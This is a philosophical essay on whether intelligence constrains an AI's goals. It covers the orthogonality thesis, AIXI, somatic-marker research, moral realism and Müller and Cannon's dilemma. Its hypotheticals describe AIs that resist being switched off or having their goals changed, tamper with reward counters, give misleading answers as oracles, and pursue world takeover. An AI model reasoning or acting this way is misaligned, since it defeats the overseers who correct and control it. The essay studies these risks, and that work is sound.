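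A determined Humean can still insist that the man is merely very strange. That position is harder to accept when the desires are cruel. Philosophers sometimes imagine a Caligula who loves torturing people and whose desires are perfectly coherent. If an agent's reasons depend only on its own coherent desires, this Caligula has good reason to torture people. Humeans can reply that we also have good reason to stop him, and that calling him irrational would add nothing to calling him cruel. Their opponents think he has a reason not to torture people, whatever he desires, and fails to see it.

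Even if Parfit is right about Tuesdays, it doesn't follow that Clip is irrational. Parfit's man cares about his own pain but makes an exception he can't justify. Clip makes no exceptions, since it values every paperclip equally and every life at nothing. To show that Clip is irrational, we would have to show that human lives give every agent a reason to care about them, whatever it wants. That claim is much stronger than the principle that we should treat like cases alike.

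Judging Clip irrational would not change what it does, either. Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly in order to predict behaviour, and he takes no side on whether Parfit's man is irrational, because the man could be an excellent planner either way.

### Whether feelings help or hinder

Clip and Guard have their weights as numbers. In people, much of the weighting seems to come from feelings, and people often assume that feelings mostly interfere with good judgement. The contrast between a cool, rational machine and billions of emotional humans relies on this assumption.

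The neurologist Antonio Damasio came to a different view after studying patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the brain's frontal lobes. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) describes one of these patients, known as E.V.R. He had a perfect score on a standard test of flexible reasoning, his memory was intact, and he solved social problems and ethical dilemmas about as well as healthy people when they were described to him in words. But in his own life he repeatedly made decisions against his interests and did not learn from the results.

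Bechara and colleagues invented the Iowa Gambling Task to reproduce this in the laboratory. Players get $2,000 in play money and turn over cards from any of four decks, without knowing the game will stop after 100 cards. Every card in two of the decks pays $100, and every card in the other two pays $50, but some cards also carry a penalty. Ten cards from a $100 deck bring in $1,000 and cost $1,250 in penalties, for a net loss of $250. Ten cards from a $50 deck bring in $500 and cost $250, for a net gain of $250.

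The 44 healthy players sampled all the decks, returned to the $100 decks for a while, then moved increasingly to the $50 ones. E.V.R. and six similar patients kept returning to the $100 decks and did no better when they played again, even months later. Nine people with damage to other parts of the brain played like the healthy group, so brain damage in general did not explain the patients' choices.

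Damasio explains this with the somatic marker hypothesis, according to which experience attaches emotional signals, felt in the body or represented in the brain, to the outcomes we imagine. Imagining a bad outcome triggers a warning signal, sometimes without our noticing. On this account, E.V.R. could still imagine the consequences of a choice, but they no longer struck him as good or bad. In a later experiment, the team measured tiny changes in sweating. Healthy players began to react before they drew from a bad deck, but the patients did not. Several patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

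The team also reported that healthy players began to choose well before they knew which decks were good, as if a gut feeling were guiding them. Maia and McClelland (2004) doubted this in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*. They asked 20 students much more detailed questions after the first 20 cards and then after every ten. Students who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better, and students reported the right strategy more reliably than they followed it. Their choices can therefore be explained without an unconscious signal, though this doesn't prove that conscious knowledge drove them.

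Maia and McClelland also point to two experiments by other researchers. In the first, the game was changed so that the good decks had the larger swings, and players sweated more before choosing a good deck. Their sweat may therefore have been a response to uncertainty rather than a warning about bad decks. In the second, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah changed the order of the cards. One of the bad decks in the original game pays $100 nine times in a row before its first penalty, which is $1,250. When they removed this early advantage, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy players. These patients may have trouble abandoning a choice that started out well, rather than a general blindness to the future.

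Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, reply that the hypothesis never required the signals to be unconscious. It came from patients with largely intact intellect but impaired emotional reactions, and the card game came later. They add that abandoning a choice requires a stop signal, which they take to be emotional. This is possible, but if any signal that makes someone change course counts as emotional, it is hard to see what result could count against the hypothesis. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, later measured players' knowledge and sweating, and found that learning followed knowledge and not a difference in bodily reactions to the decks. The patients' difficulties in life are real, but the card game is rather weak evidence that missing gut feelings cause them.

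Other experiments help show which parts of prioritising this brain damage affects. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, had 13 patients choose repeatedly between artworks, between chocolate bars and between gambles. Like earlier researchers, they found that such patients make circular choices unusually often, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. But someone who keeps changing their mind will also make circular choices by accident. On a test that allows for this, none of the 13 had truly circular preferences. Their preferences were less steady than other people's but still consistent underneath.

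Ventromedial damage can even improve performance. In *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* (Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021), people picked one of two options and then bet on whether it would win. MJ, a patient with ventromedial damage on both sides of the brain, won £114, while 33 healthy players won about £14 on average. MJ was no better at picking winners, but he bet high when his option was likely to win, and his previous bet influenced him less than it did the others. Yet he can take more than half an hour to choose from a restaurant menu. This may be because the betting task gave him a clear goal and he only had to work out how to reach it, whereas a menu offers many dishes and no goal beyond choosing something he fancies. But MJ is only one patient, and he may struggle with menus for some other reason.

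There is also some evidence that brain damage can change how much a person does for others, in either direction. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (2024) describes an experiment in which 25 patients with damage to this region could rest or make an effort to earn rewards for themselves or someone else. When someone else would benefit, they earned less and used less force than healthy people and patients with other brain damage. The effect depended on where in the region the damage was, and damage towards the side made people more generous.

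Feelings can also hinder decisions. In *Performance Under Stress* (2018), participants who played the card game under stress didn't learn enough about the decks to play well. *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (2024) reports that people tend to stick with a chosen goal even when switching would be better for them, and that patients with ventromedial damage do this less. This region seems to keep people committed to their goals, which is useful only while those goals are worth pursuing.

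These patients all still have emotions. MJ's mood and motivation are normal, and he can lose his temper for an hour over very little. We therefore can't treat them as models of an unfeeling machine. If Damasio is entirely right about people, his patients have lost part of the mechanism humans use to weigh outcomes, but a machine could use a different one. A chess program, for example, gives up a pawn to save its queen because it assigns the queen a higher value.

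But a machine without feelings would still need weights. If it gave no weight to anything, the repair, the warning and its own survival would all score 0, and it would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. Unless some truths would motivate any agent that understood them, its priorities have to come from how people designed or trained it, and an unfeeling machine could have Clip's weights as easily as Guard's.

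## The orthogonality thesis: whether intelligence limits what an agent can want

Clip, which cares about paperclips and not at all about human lives, only had to choose between two ways of spending an hour, and a very simple program could do that. The hopeful argument is about far more intelligent machines. Someone can accept that a simple program might have Clip's values but doubt that a superintelligence could. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a superintelligence could have them too.

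### What the thesis claims

Bostrom writes, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like east–west and north–south on a map, where how far east a town lies doesn't limit how far north it can be. Likewise, Bostrom thinks an agent's intelligence hardly limits what it can want for its own sake.

Bostrom says only that "more or less" any level of intelligence could in principle go with "more or less" any final goal, which allows for some exceptions. A very simple mind can't hold a very complex goal, because it lacks the memory. A mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might be intelligent at first but probably wouldn't stay so for long. Armstrong goes further and says the thesis is false if taken literally. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to impress people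 who would like the agent to be less capable, and goals too unwieldy to act on, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to look up. Neither exception helps the hopeful argument much, since "make as many paperclips as possible" is short and doesn't mention intelligence.

The thesis is about intelligence in Bostrom's narrow sense, not rationality, so it doesn't depend on whether indifference to future Tuesdays is irrational. Someone who believes that a fully rational agent would see what is right and do it can still accept the thesis, as long as an agent could plan superbly without being fully rational in that sense. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online encyclopedia article on Yudkowsky's version of the claim, points out that defining "intelligent" to exclude paperclip makers would not make such a machine any less powerful.

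### Whether a belief can move an agent by itself

More intelligent agents tend to learn more. If some truths would make any agent that learned them want certain things, intelligence would affect final goals. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, calls this the motivating belief objection.

The objection fails if Hume was right that beliefs move people to act only when combined with a desire, a view known as the Humean theory of motivation. Suppose three people believe it is about to rain. One takes an umbrella because she wants to stay dry, one leaves his hose in the shed because he wants his garden watered, and a child runs outside because she wants to get wet. They act differently because they want different things. On this theory, an agent could learn everything about human suffering and do nothing about it, unless it already wanted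 something that made suffering relevant.

Philosophers still disagree about the Humean theory, so Bostrom gives three ways the thesis could be true without it. One is that beliefs might motivate an agent by themselves, but a strong enough standing desire could outweigh them. An agent might be slightly reluctant to harm people and still do so because it wanted paperclips much more. The blog post replies that a committed moral realist won't accept this, because moral beliefs seem the most likely to outweigh even strong desires.

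Another possibility is that high intelligence doesn't bring the motivating beliefs with it, so an agent could plan extremely well and never come to believe that cruelty is wrong. According to the blog post, this possibility is harder to refute, though developers would presumably want their AI to acquire true beliefs. An agent that deals with people would need to know that they think cruelty is wrong to predict their behaviour well, but it could know this without sharing the belief, just as someone can study a religion without adopting it.

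Bostrom's last suggestion is that someone might build a powerful optimiser so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs or desires. This seems the weakest of his three suggestions. A system that is good at reaching goals has to keep track of the state of the world, and whatever does this is at least rather like a belief.

The orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume's theory of motivation, but it would be false if every sufficiently intelligent agent formed moral beliefs and those beliefs overrode everything else it wanted.

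### AIXI and agents that could exist in theory

Armstrong asks what kinds of agents could exist, so he avoids the dispute about motivation. He argues in three steps, from theoretical agents to human-level AI and then to superintelligence.

His main theoretical example is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published in 2000. After each action, AIXI receives an observation and a numerical reward, and it tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. It starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings, so it considers every computer program that might be producing what it observes. It drops the programs that conflict with its observations and weights the rest by length, halving the weight for each extra bit. It then works out how much reward each course of action would bring under each remaining program, and chooses the course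 with the highest weighted average.

Suppose AIXI can press one of two buttons and only two programs remain, one of them two bits shorter than the other. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 80% and the longer one 20%. Under the shorter program, the left button gives a reward of 5 and the right button gives 3. Under the longer one, the left button gives 0 and the right button gives 10. The expected reward is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 for the left button and 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4 for the right, so AIXI presses the right button. The full version does this for infinitely many programs, and no procedure can determine in general which of them will ever finish running. No computer could therefore run AIXI, although programmers can approximate it.

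Armstrong's argument depends on AIXI's calculation being the same whatever the reward is for. AIXI will use all its skill to save lives if someone rewards it for that, or to make paperclips if someone rewards it for that instead. Armstrong points out that we can turn any goal we can measure into a reward.

Strictly speaking, though, AIXI maximises reward, not paperclips. If it could take control of whatever delivers the reward, it would have no further use for paperclips. Arbital acknowledges that a computable relative of AIXI can care only about its own sensory data, and that it would be hard to make it care about, say, creating diamonds in the outside world. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) partly addresses this by extending AIXI to a much wider class of utility functions, which can assign a value to any whole history of actions and observations,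 and proves that a best policy exists for these too. This allows many more goals, but they still concern only what the agent does and observes.

Armstrong also calls AIXI the best possible reward maximiser, which is too strong. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that with an unfortunate choice of language, AIXI behaves very badly and doesn't explore enough to recover. Its measured intelligence can also be close to the minimum if the measure uses a different language. The theory remains influential, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, treats universal AI as the endpoint of machine intelligence. The problem with languages concerns how AIXI forms its beliefs, so it gives us no reason to think that AIXI would be worse at making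 paperclips than at saving lives.

### From theory to machines that people could build

We can learn little about real machines from an agent that no computer can run, so Armstrong adds a thought experiment. Imagine that a being like AIXI tries to design an efficient agent that could exist in our universe and would pursue some goal, G. If the being succeeded, a real agent could have goal G. Anyone who denies that such an agent is possible must also claim that the being would fail however clever it was, that no training could produce the agent, and that even a rich and highly motivated society could not pursue G effectively. Armstrong finds the claim about societies especially hard to believe, given what people have organised themselves to do.

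The superhuman designer doesn't add much to the argument, because a critic who thinks that no such agent is possible will say that the designer would fail. The point about societies is more convincing, and Arbital makes it with a simpler example. If rich aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip, we would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. We would study metals, build factories and keep ourselves fed. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same planning problem, and it is hard to see why the lack of payment would make planning harder.

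Arbital distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that a very intelligent agent devoted to making paperclips is possible. The strong form adds that such an agent needs no special complication or mental defect, so building it involves no extra difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. The example of aliens who pay people to make paperclips supports the weak form well but the strong form less well, because people working for money don't have to regard paperclips as worth having. Perhaps an agent that did would need a blind spot to keep it from noticing how pointless they are, and this would limit its intelligence. Arbital accepts that the strong form would then be false, but replies that an agent judges any change to its goals by the goals it has now. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he could foresee the killings and was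 against them. Similarly, a paperclip maker would refuse to become kinder because that would mean fewer paperclips.

A less convincing argument for the thesis is that the space of possible minds is so large that it must contain nearly every combination of intelligence and goals. A commenter in Arbital's *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal* objects that size alone doesn't show that something exists, since there are infinitely many whole numbers but none has two different prime factorisations.

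For the second step, Armstrong assumes that people can build human-level AI and argues that they could then give it a very wide range of goals. Humans already include saints, serial killers and conceptual artists, and an AI modelled closely on a human mind could presumably share the goals of any of them. For goals that no human has, he suggests building a machine from a capable planner, whose main goal is to avoid punishment, and a simple mechanism that counts paperclips and punishes the planner when there are too few. The machine would then work to make paperclips, but less reliably than Clip, because the planner could avoid punishment more easily by tampering with the counter. Armstrong says that arguments like these make the thesis more likely for machines we could build but don't prove it.

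The third step concerns superintelligence, where Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable. Some people believe that all superintelligent machines would end up with one of a few goals, whatever their designers intended. Armstrong replies that designers with bad aims would do everything they could to prevent this, and that the belief is true only if they fail every time. He also quotes a commenter who asked how good a chess program would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. That example is a little unfair, since a chess program has no information about hungry people.

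His better argument uses an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Suppose we connect an oracle to a human-level AI that wants paperclips. The AI asks about each possible action and picks the one that would lead to the most paperclips. Together they are a superintelligent paperclip maker, even if the oracle has no interest in paperclips. To deny that this is possible, we would have to say that nobody could build an oracle, or that it would answer truthfully only for certain users. People already use language models a little like this, since the same model can help two rival firms plan against each other.

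An oracle with aims of its own, though, might give misleading answers, and the machine asking the questions might be unable to tell. Armstrong similarly concedes that another of his proposals, in which a committee of human-level AIs supervises a superintelligence, would fail if the superintelligence could trick any committee. His third step is therefore more persuasive for systems somewhat beyond human ability than for systems vastly beyond it.

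### Possible goals and likely goals

Bostrom and Armstrong give good reasons to think that a very intelligent agent with almost any goal is possible, and weaker reasons to think that people could build one. People often think they showed that we can't infer anything about an AI's likely goals from its intelligence, which is a different claim. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay by a critic in the effective altruism movement, separates these claims. In one poll by its author, 14 of 16 people answered that the thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 people chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The samples are tiny and the two results conflict, but they suggest that the name "orthogonality" confuses people.

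Even if an intelligent AI could have any goal, some goals are more likely than others because developers try to choose them. Developers mostly want products that help their customers and don't kill anyone, and Armstrong expects them to aim at a narrow range of goals. They may miss, but their efforts still make some results more likely. Even Bostrom's remark that simple goals would be easier to build in than human ones implies that goals are not all equally likely.

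A goal may be easier to build into some kinds of system than others. In a comment on *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor gives the example of training a program to play the video game Minecraft. Rewarding the program only when it beats the game fails in practice, because it hardly ever gets that far. Rewarding it for exploring and collecting resources works much better. A program trained by trial and error is therefore more likely to become skilled with some goals than with others. Taylor allows that some other design might suit every goal equally well, which is all the weak form of the thesis requires.

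If intelligence does make some goals more likely, they may not be kind ones. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, considers which goals would win out among competing machines that improve themselves. Its author accepts that a highly intelligent machine could want only to make paperclips, but doesn't expect such a machine to win. "Paperclip" is a human concept, and the author argues that the machine would have to keep translating it as its understanding of physics changed. Machines that simply wanted to become more intelligent wouldn't have to do this, so they would tend to win. But a paperclip maker would also value intelligence, as a means, so the argument depends on how much of a disadvantage this translation is, which nobody has measured. The author also admits that a machine with a stupid goal might win early and shut out its rivals. Even if the argument is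 right, the winners would want more intelligence and have no particular concern for people, and the author expressly doesn't predict peaceful coexistence.

The thesis doesn't imply that any given system will be hostile or indifferent. A superintelligent Guard, which values lives far above paperclips, is just as possible as a superintelligent Clip. Arbital concludes both that people could build a kind AI and that an AI they got wrong would not become kind on its own. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also uses the thesis cautiously, observing that being very capable doesn't guarantee that a system will care about human welfare or dislike power. He concludes that if most goals would give an agent reasons to seek power, we shouldn't be extremely confident in advance that a particular agent won't seek it. To say more, we need to know something about how the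 agent came about. Bostrom suggests looking at its designers' goals and competence or, if it is a copy of a human mind, at the person they copied.

### Intelligence and values that develop together

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the thesis separates intelligence from values, which can't be done in practice. For example, an animal that spits out a bitter berry is judging it to be bad, and in effect predicting that it is poisonous. Eyes, too, pick out food, danger and obstacles rather than recording everything equally. In his view, knowledge and values evolved together because both helped organisms stay alive, so values are part of an animal's intelligence from the start.

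The usual reply is that this describes how minds have typically arisen, whereas the thesis is about which minds are possible. Birds, bats and insects all fly by flapping their wings, but aeroplanes don't. Bostrom would agree with much of what Heylighen says about animals. He expects even aliens, if they evolved, to have motives related to food, injury and offspring, and he contrasts them with artificial minds for that reason.

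Heylighen also argues that any intelligence needs values, however it came about, which this reply doesn't address. He appeals to the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts and possibilities are relevant to a decision. In chess there are about 30 possible moves at each turn and about 60 turns in a game, which gives roughly 30^60, or 4 × 10^88, possible games. That is more than the number of particles in the universe, so no computer could examine them all, and the real world is far more complicated than chess. He thinks an agent with one fixed goal and an otherwise neutral intelligence would be lost among the possibilities, unable even to list everything that might get in the way of making paperclips, from hurricanes to termites.

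Chess also shows what is wrong with this argument. The best programs play far better than any human, and their only goal is to win. They estimate how promising a position is without following every line to the end. These estimates are values in Heylighen's sense, but they all come from the goal of winning. In one variant of chess, a player wins by losing all their pieces, and programs can play that well too, using quite different estimates. An intelligent agent needs a sense of what is relevant, but what is relevant depends on what it wants. Clip would need to notice a rise in the price of steel, but it could do that without caring about steelworkers.

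Heylighen could answer that chess has fixed rules and that only an agent with many different values could cope with the real world. He may be right that such an agent would adapt better. But to be dangerous, a paperclip maker would only have to be better than people at dealing with the obstacles it met. It wouldn't have to list them all in advance, just as a factory manager doesn't have to list every possible accident before opening the factory.

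### What survives for systems trained on human text

The objection is much stronger for the systems that companies now build. A language model learns facts and values from the same human writing, by learning to predict how a text will continue. Heylighen gives the example of a sentence that begins "Killing innocent people is", which a model is very likely to continue with "morally wrong" and very unlikely to continue with "a type of motor sport". If asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible, a model won't propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing it has learned makes that a plausible suggestion. Pointing out that other minds are possible doesn't answer this argument, which gives a good reason to expect that models trained on human writing will start much closer to human values than an arbitrary possible mind would.

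However, Heylighen goes too far in concluding that the thesis doesn't apply to language models. Human writing includes murderers' confessions, propaganda and the speeches of villains, and a model that predicts text well must be able to continue these too. The values in its answers depend partly on what someone asks for. Heylighen accepts that a user might ask for help with a bomb or a blackmail note, that developers therefore have to train their models to refuse, and that people sometimes get around this training. He also describes models that agree with users so readily that they encourage their delusions. Developers would have much less of this work to do if knowledge always brought good values.

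His account also contains a tension. He says that a language model has no goals of its own and takes them from its users. But then the same model, with the same knowledge and skill, can work for either a doctor or a blackmailer, which is quite close to the orthogonality thesis.

Wyeth and Hutter note that developers train these systems mainly to predict text, but that reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results, also plays an important role. A model that learned decent values from books might keep them through this later training, or it might learn to pursue whatever earned the reward. Heylighen is hopeful about such training but doesn't test how much of the original values survives it.

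His closing warning fits the thesis fairly well. He thinks AI agents could become dangerous if they could copy themselves and the best copiers spread. They might eventually compete with us for electricity, much as organisms compete for food. These agents could be just as intelligent as helpful ones, and their intelligence would make them harder to stop.

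## Whether an agent that understood ethics would change its goals

Clip could read every book on ethics ever written. If some of what it read were true, and if nobody could grasp those truths without being moved by them, then enough learning would make Clip care about human lives. This is probably the best argument for thinking that intelligence leads to good values. It has four premises:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants.
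2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them.
3. Discovering them would move the agent to act on them.
4. That motive would outweigh the agent's other goals.

If all four claims are true, a sufficiently intelligent agent will act morally whatever its designers built it to do. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, calls the hoped-for result natural alignment, in which an AI shares our values because it has discovered them for itself. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) is more sceptical. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, he calls the four claims together the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and points out that philosophers dispute every one of them.

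### Whether there are moral truths to discover

The first premise is moral realism. On this view, torturing someone for fun would be wrong even if everybody on Earth approved of it. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 65% of those who study the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism.

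If realism is false, there are no moral truths for the agent to discover, so the argument fails. Intelligence might still improve some agents' values. People who learn in detail what slavery was like usually become more opposed to it, and this could happen even without moral truths. But it happens because they already care about suffering to some extent. Clip could learn the same details and treat them as more facts about humans.

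### Whether a superintelligence would discover them

Nobody can see or touch moral or mathematical truths, yet machines have become very good at discovering mathematical ones. It would be odd if a superintelligence could master calculus and logic but couldn't work out that cruelty is wrong.

However, mathematicians can check a proof line by line, whereas in ethics we mostly compare principles with our judgements about particular cases and revise whichever we are less sure of. This makes our moral beliefs more coherent, but several very different sets of beliefs might be equally coherent, with nothing to show which is true. An agent that started with Clip's outlook might only end up with a more coherent version of it. Realists can reply that people sometimes learn something new by reflecting, as when someone brought up to despise foreigners comes to see that they matter as much as anyone else.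 But it is hard to say how much of that change comes from reasoning and how much from sympathy the person already had.

Bostrom adds that an agent might plan flawlessly but lack another faculty needed to fully understand moral facts. Similarly, a tone-deaf physicist can know everything about sound waves without hearing why a melody is sad.

Dung discusses a more empirical argument from the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths in support. If he is right, a system that never learned to respond to moral considerations would probably have trouble becoming superintelligent, though he doesn't claim it would be impossible. His argument is close to Heylighen's view that intelligence and values develop together.

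In a weaker sense, the second premise is almost certainly true. A superintelligence would at least know what people believe about right and wrong. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) warns against assuming that its understanding of morality would be primitive, since even a language model can explain why it shouldn't give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. But Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, distinguishes moral reasoning, which includes working out which principles to follow, from moral intentionality, which is intending to do what is right. For an AI to count as having an ethics of its own, Lu also requires moral reflection, the capacity to revise its own principles when it finds that they conflict. Unless the third premise is true, an agent could be excellent at moral reasoning and have no moral intentions.

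### Whether knowing what is right would move it

Kant thought that reason alone could motivate us to act. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) summarises his view as being that more rational beings understand better what is moral and are also more motivated to do it. One of Kant's examples is a man who borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing he can't. If everybody in need did this, nobody would believe such promises and the trick would stop working. The man needs other people to follow a rule he is breaking, and Kant thought that nobody could rationally want everyone to act as he does.

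Clip could understand all of this and still borrow the money. Its plan works as long as people believe promises now, and they do. To show that Clip has made a mistake, a Kantian has to say that rationality involves more than finding means to ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), the opposite view, that practical rationality is only finding means to ends, appears to threaten the "rational authority" of morality. Kantians may be right that rationality involves more, but a machine could be a superb planner without having the other parts of it.

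Another argument that understanding ethics would change an agent's goals relies on motivational internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act right is thereby moved, at least somewhat, to do it. If someone said that eating meat is terribly wrong but ordered steak every evening without hesitation or regret, most of us would doubt that she believed what she said. If internalism is true, a superintelligence that judged killing to be wrong would be at least slightly reluctant to kill.

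The usual counterexample is the amoralist, who understands morality but doesn't care about it. An amoralist could be a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics and gives friends good moral advice, but feels no inclination to follow it. Externalists say that this professor makes sincere moral judgements and is unmoved by them. Internalists usually allow that such a person could exist, but deny that the professor is really making moral judgements. Perhaps when the professor calls something "wrong", the professor only means that other people call it wrong.

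Dung argues that this makes internalism much less reassuring. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, so it doesn't predict how an agent will behave. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist could only conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong. Internalism therefore supports the third premise but makes the second much harder to defend, because if nobody can make a moral judgement without the right motive, we can no longer assume that intelligence alone would enable an agent to make one.

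The professor can already predict what moral people will do, explain their reasons and apply their principles to new cases. An internalist could answer that the professor still lacks some knowledge that a superintelligence would have. But if the professor differs from moral people only in not caring, calling this a gap in knowledge gives us no reason to expect that more intelligence would fill it.

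Many internalists claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine may be neither. Realism and internalism are also in some tension, because if a moral truth holds whatever anyone wants, it seems an agent could know it without wanting anything in particular. In the survey, 41% of the specialists accepted or leaned towards internalism and 45% towards externalism. If the two questions were unrelated, about 27% would be both realists and internalists. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower.

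Internalism is not enough to support the fourth premise, because a stronger desire could still outweigh the moral motive. Suppose that Clip's moral insight led it to value a human life as much as five paperclips. It would score warning people about the flood at 50 and repairing the machine at 90, so it would still make the repair. A realist may reply that moral reasons outweigh all others and that an agent that understood them would see this, but that would not establish that the agent would act on them.

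### How confident the argument should make us

People who find moral realism very plausible sometimes conclude that we should be only about 50% confident in the orthogonality thesis. They compare Clip with Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. A fully rational person would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad pain is, and they think a vastly intelligent agent would likewise see that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't. They add that AI is supposed to be dangerous because it can reason about everything, so it would be strange if ethics were the one exception. Humans evolved to reproduce, but we have used our general reasoning to question many of the desires evolution gave us.

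The comparison with Parfit's man supports this less than it seems to. He has no false beliefs for extra intelligence to correct, so if he is irrational, it is only because of his preferences. The argument can't assume that a very intelligent agent must also have rational preferences, because that is what it is meant to prove. The realist's best response is that reasoning well about what to want may be part of reasoning well in general, as it often seems to be in people.

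The number also looks too high for an argument with four premises. Someone who gives moral realism an 85% chance must give each of the other three premises about 84%, assuming the earlier ones are true, for all four to have a 50% chance of being true together. That is very optimistic about internalism, which fewer than half of the specialists accept. With 85% for realism, 80% for discovery and 50% for each of the last two, the result is 17%. These figures are only illustrative, and counting philosophers is a crude way to estimate whether a view is right. A weaker claim, that intelligence makes good values somewhat more likely, would deserve more confidence.

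Häggström thinks we should give the Tall Order some probability above zero, and that this lowers the risk of catastrophe without removing it. In 2021 he put the risk that AI would destroy humanity within a hundred years at around 10%.

### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Müller and Cannon attack the usual argument that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction, without first trying to prove that moral truths exist. As they reconstruct it, the argument has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think each premise is true on some reading, but that "intelligence" means something different in each.

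They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and his general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders and stay alive, but the problem he has to solve stays the same. The general has to keep asking what the problem is. As the battle changes, she decides which aims matter, and she may withdraw and lose a battle to win the war. The soldier has instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. The general has general intelligence in the wide sense, because she can reconsider what she is trying to do.

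Müller and Cannon argue that an AI would have to be like the general to escape human control. A chess program is far better than any human at chess, but it can't reason about anything outside the board. To become dangerous, it would have to think beyond the game and recognise that it needs electricity, or that it could win by killing its opponent. If it could do that, they see no reason why it wouldn't also ask whether winning at chess is worth such measures. So an AI able to take over, like the general, might well reconsider its goal. An AI like the soldier might have any goal, but it couldn't take over.

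Müller and Cannon imagine "AlphaGo+++", a hugely improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. According to the usual picture, it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent. It could also realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, that dominating the world would help, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it supposedly couldn't think that winning by superior play is more honourable than bribery, or that it is responsible for its actions. Nor could it think that world domination may cause suffering and violate people's rights, that it should avoid stabbing someone because it hurts them, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this line between the thoughts it could and couldn't have arbitrary.

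They list four ways in which a superintelligence might keep a terrible goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able but not inclined to. It might reflect but never revise them, or revise them and fail to act on the new ones. They think each suggestion conflicts with the fact that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act accordingly. But this shows only that a generally intelligent agent can do so, not that every such agent would. Plenty of intelligent people have reflected on bad goals and kept them.

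Müller and Cannon consider two claims that could rescue the case for existential risk from AI. The first is that no goal is better than any other, which they say needs a defence it hasn't received. The second is that an agent could see what is right and not be moved to do it, which they doubt is possible. They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument for existential risk from AI, but acknowledge that they may be mistaken and that an AI with only instrumental intelligence could still do very serious damage.

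### Whether reflecting on a goal leads to revising it

Häggström replies that the case for risk needs only instrumental intelligence. Almost any mental ability can serve some goal, including the ability to step back from a problem. Müller and Cannon's own example tends to support him. Their general gives up a battle to win the war, and they never have her ask whether the war is worth winning.

He accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since otherwise it would lack an ability that humans have. He also argues that if it revised its goals, it would have to act on the new ones, because an AI's goals are whatever it acts to achieve. It would certainly reflect on its instrumental goals, as any good planner does. He is less sure how often it would reflect on its final goal, and this may depend on its design.

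Häggström argues, as Arbital does with Gandhi and the pill, that an agent that understood ethics would judge any new goal by its current one. A paperclip maker that wondered whether to protect ecosystems instead would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, so it should nearly always keep making paperclips.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow outlook and see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never really have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier, then switch". He later admitted that this is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a final goal that stays fixed under reflection, which a believer in the Tall Order denies.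 The answer also makes his position very hard to refute, since he could redescribe any change of final goal in the same way.

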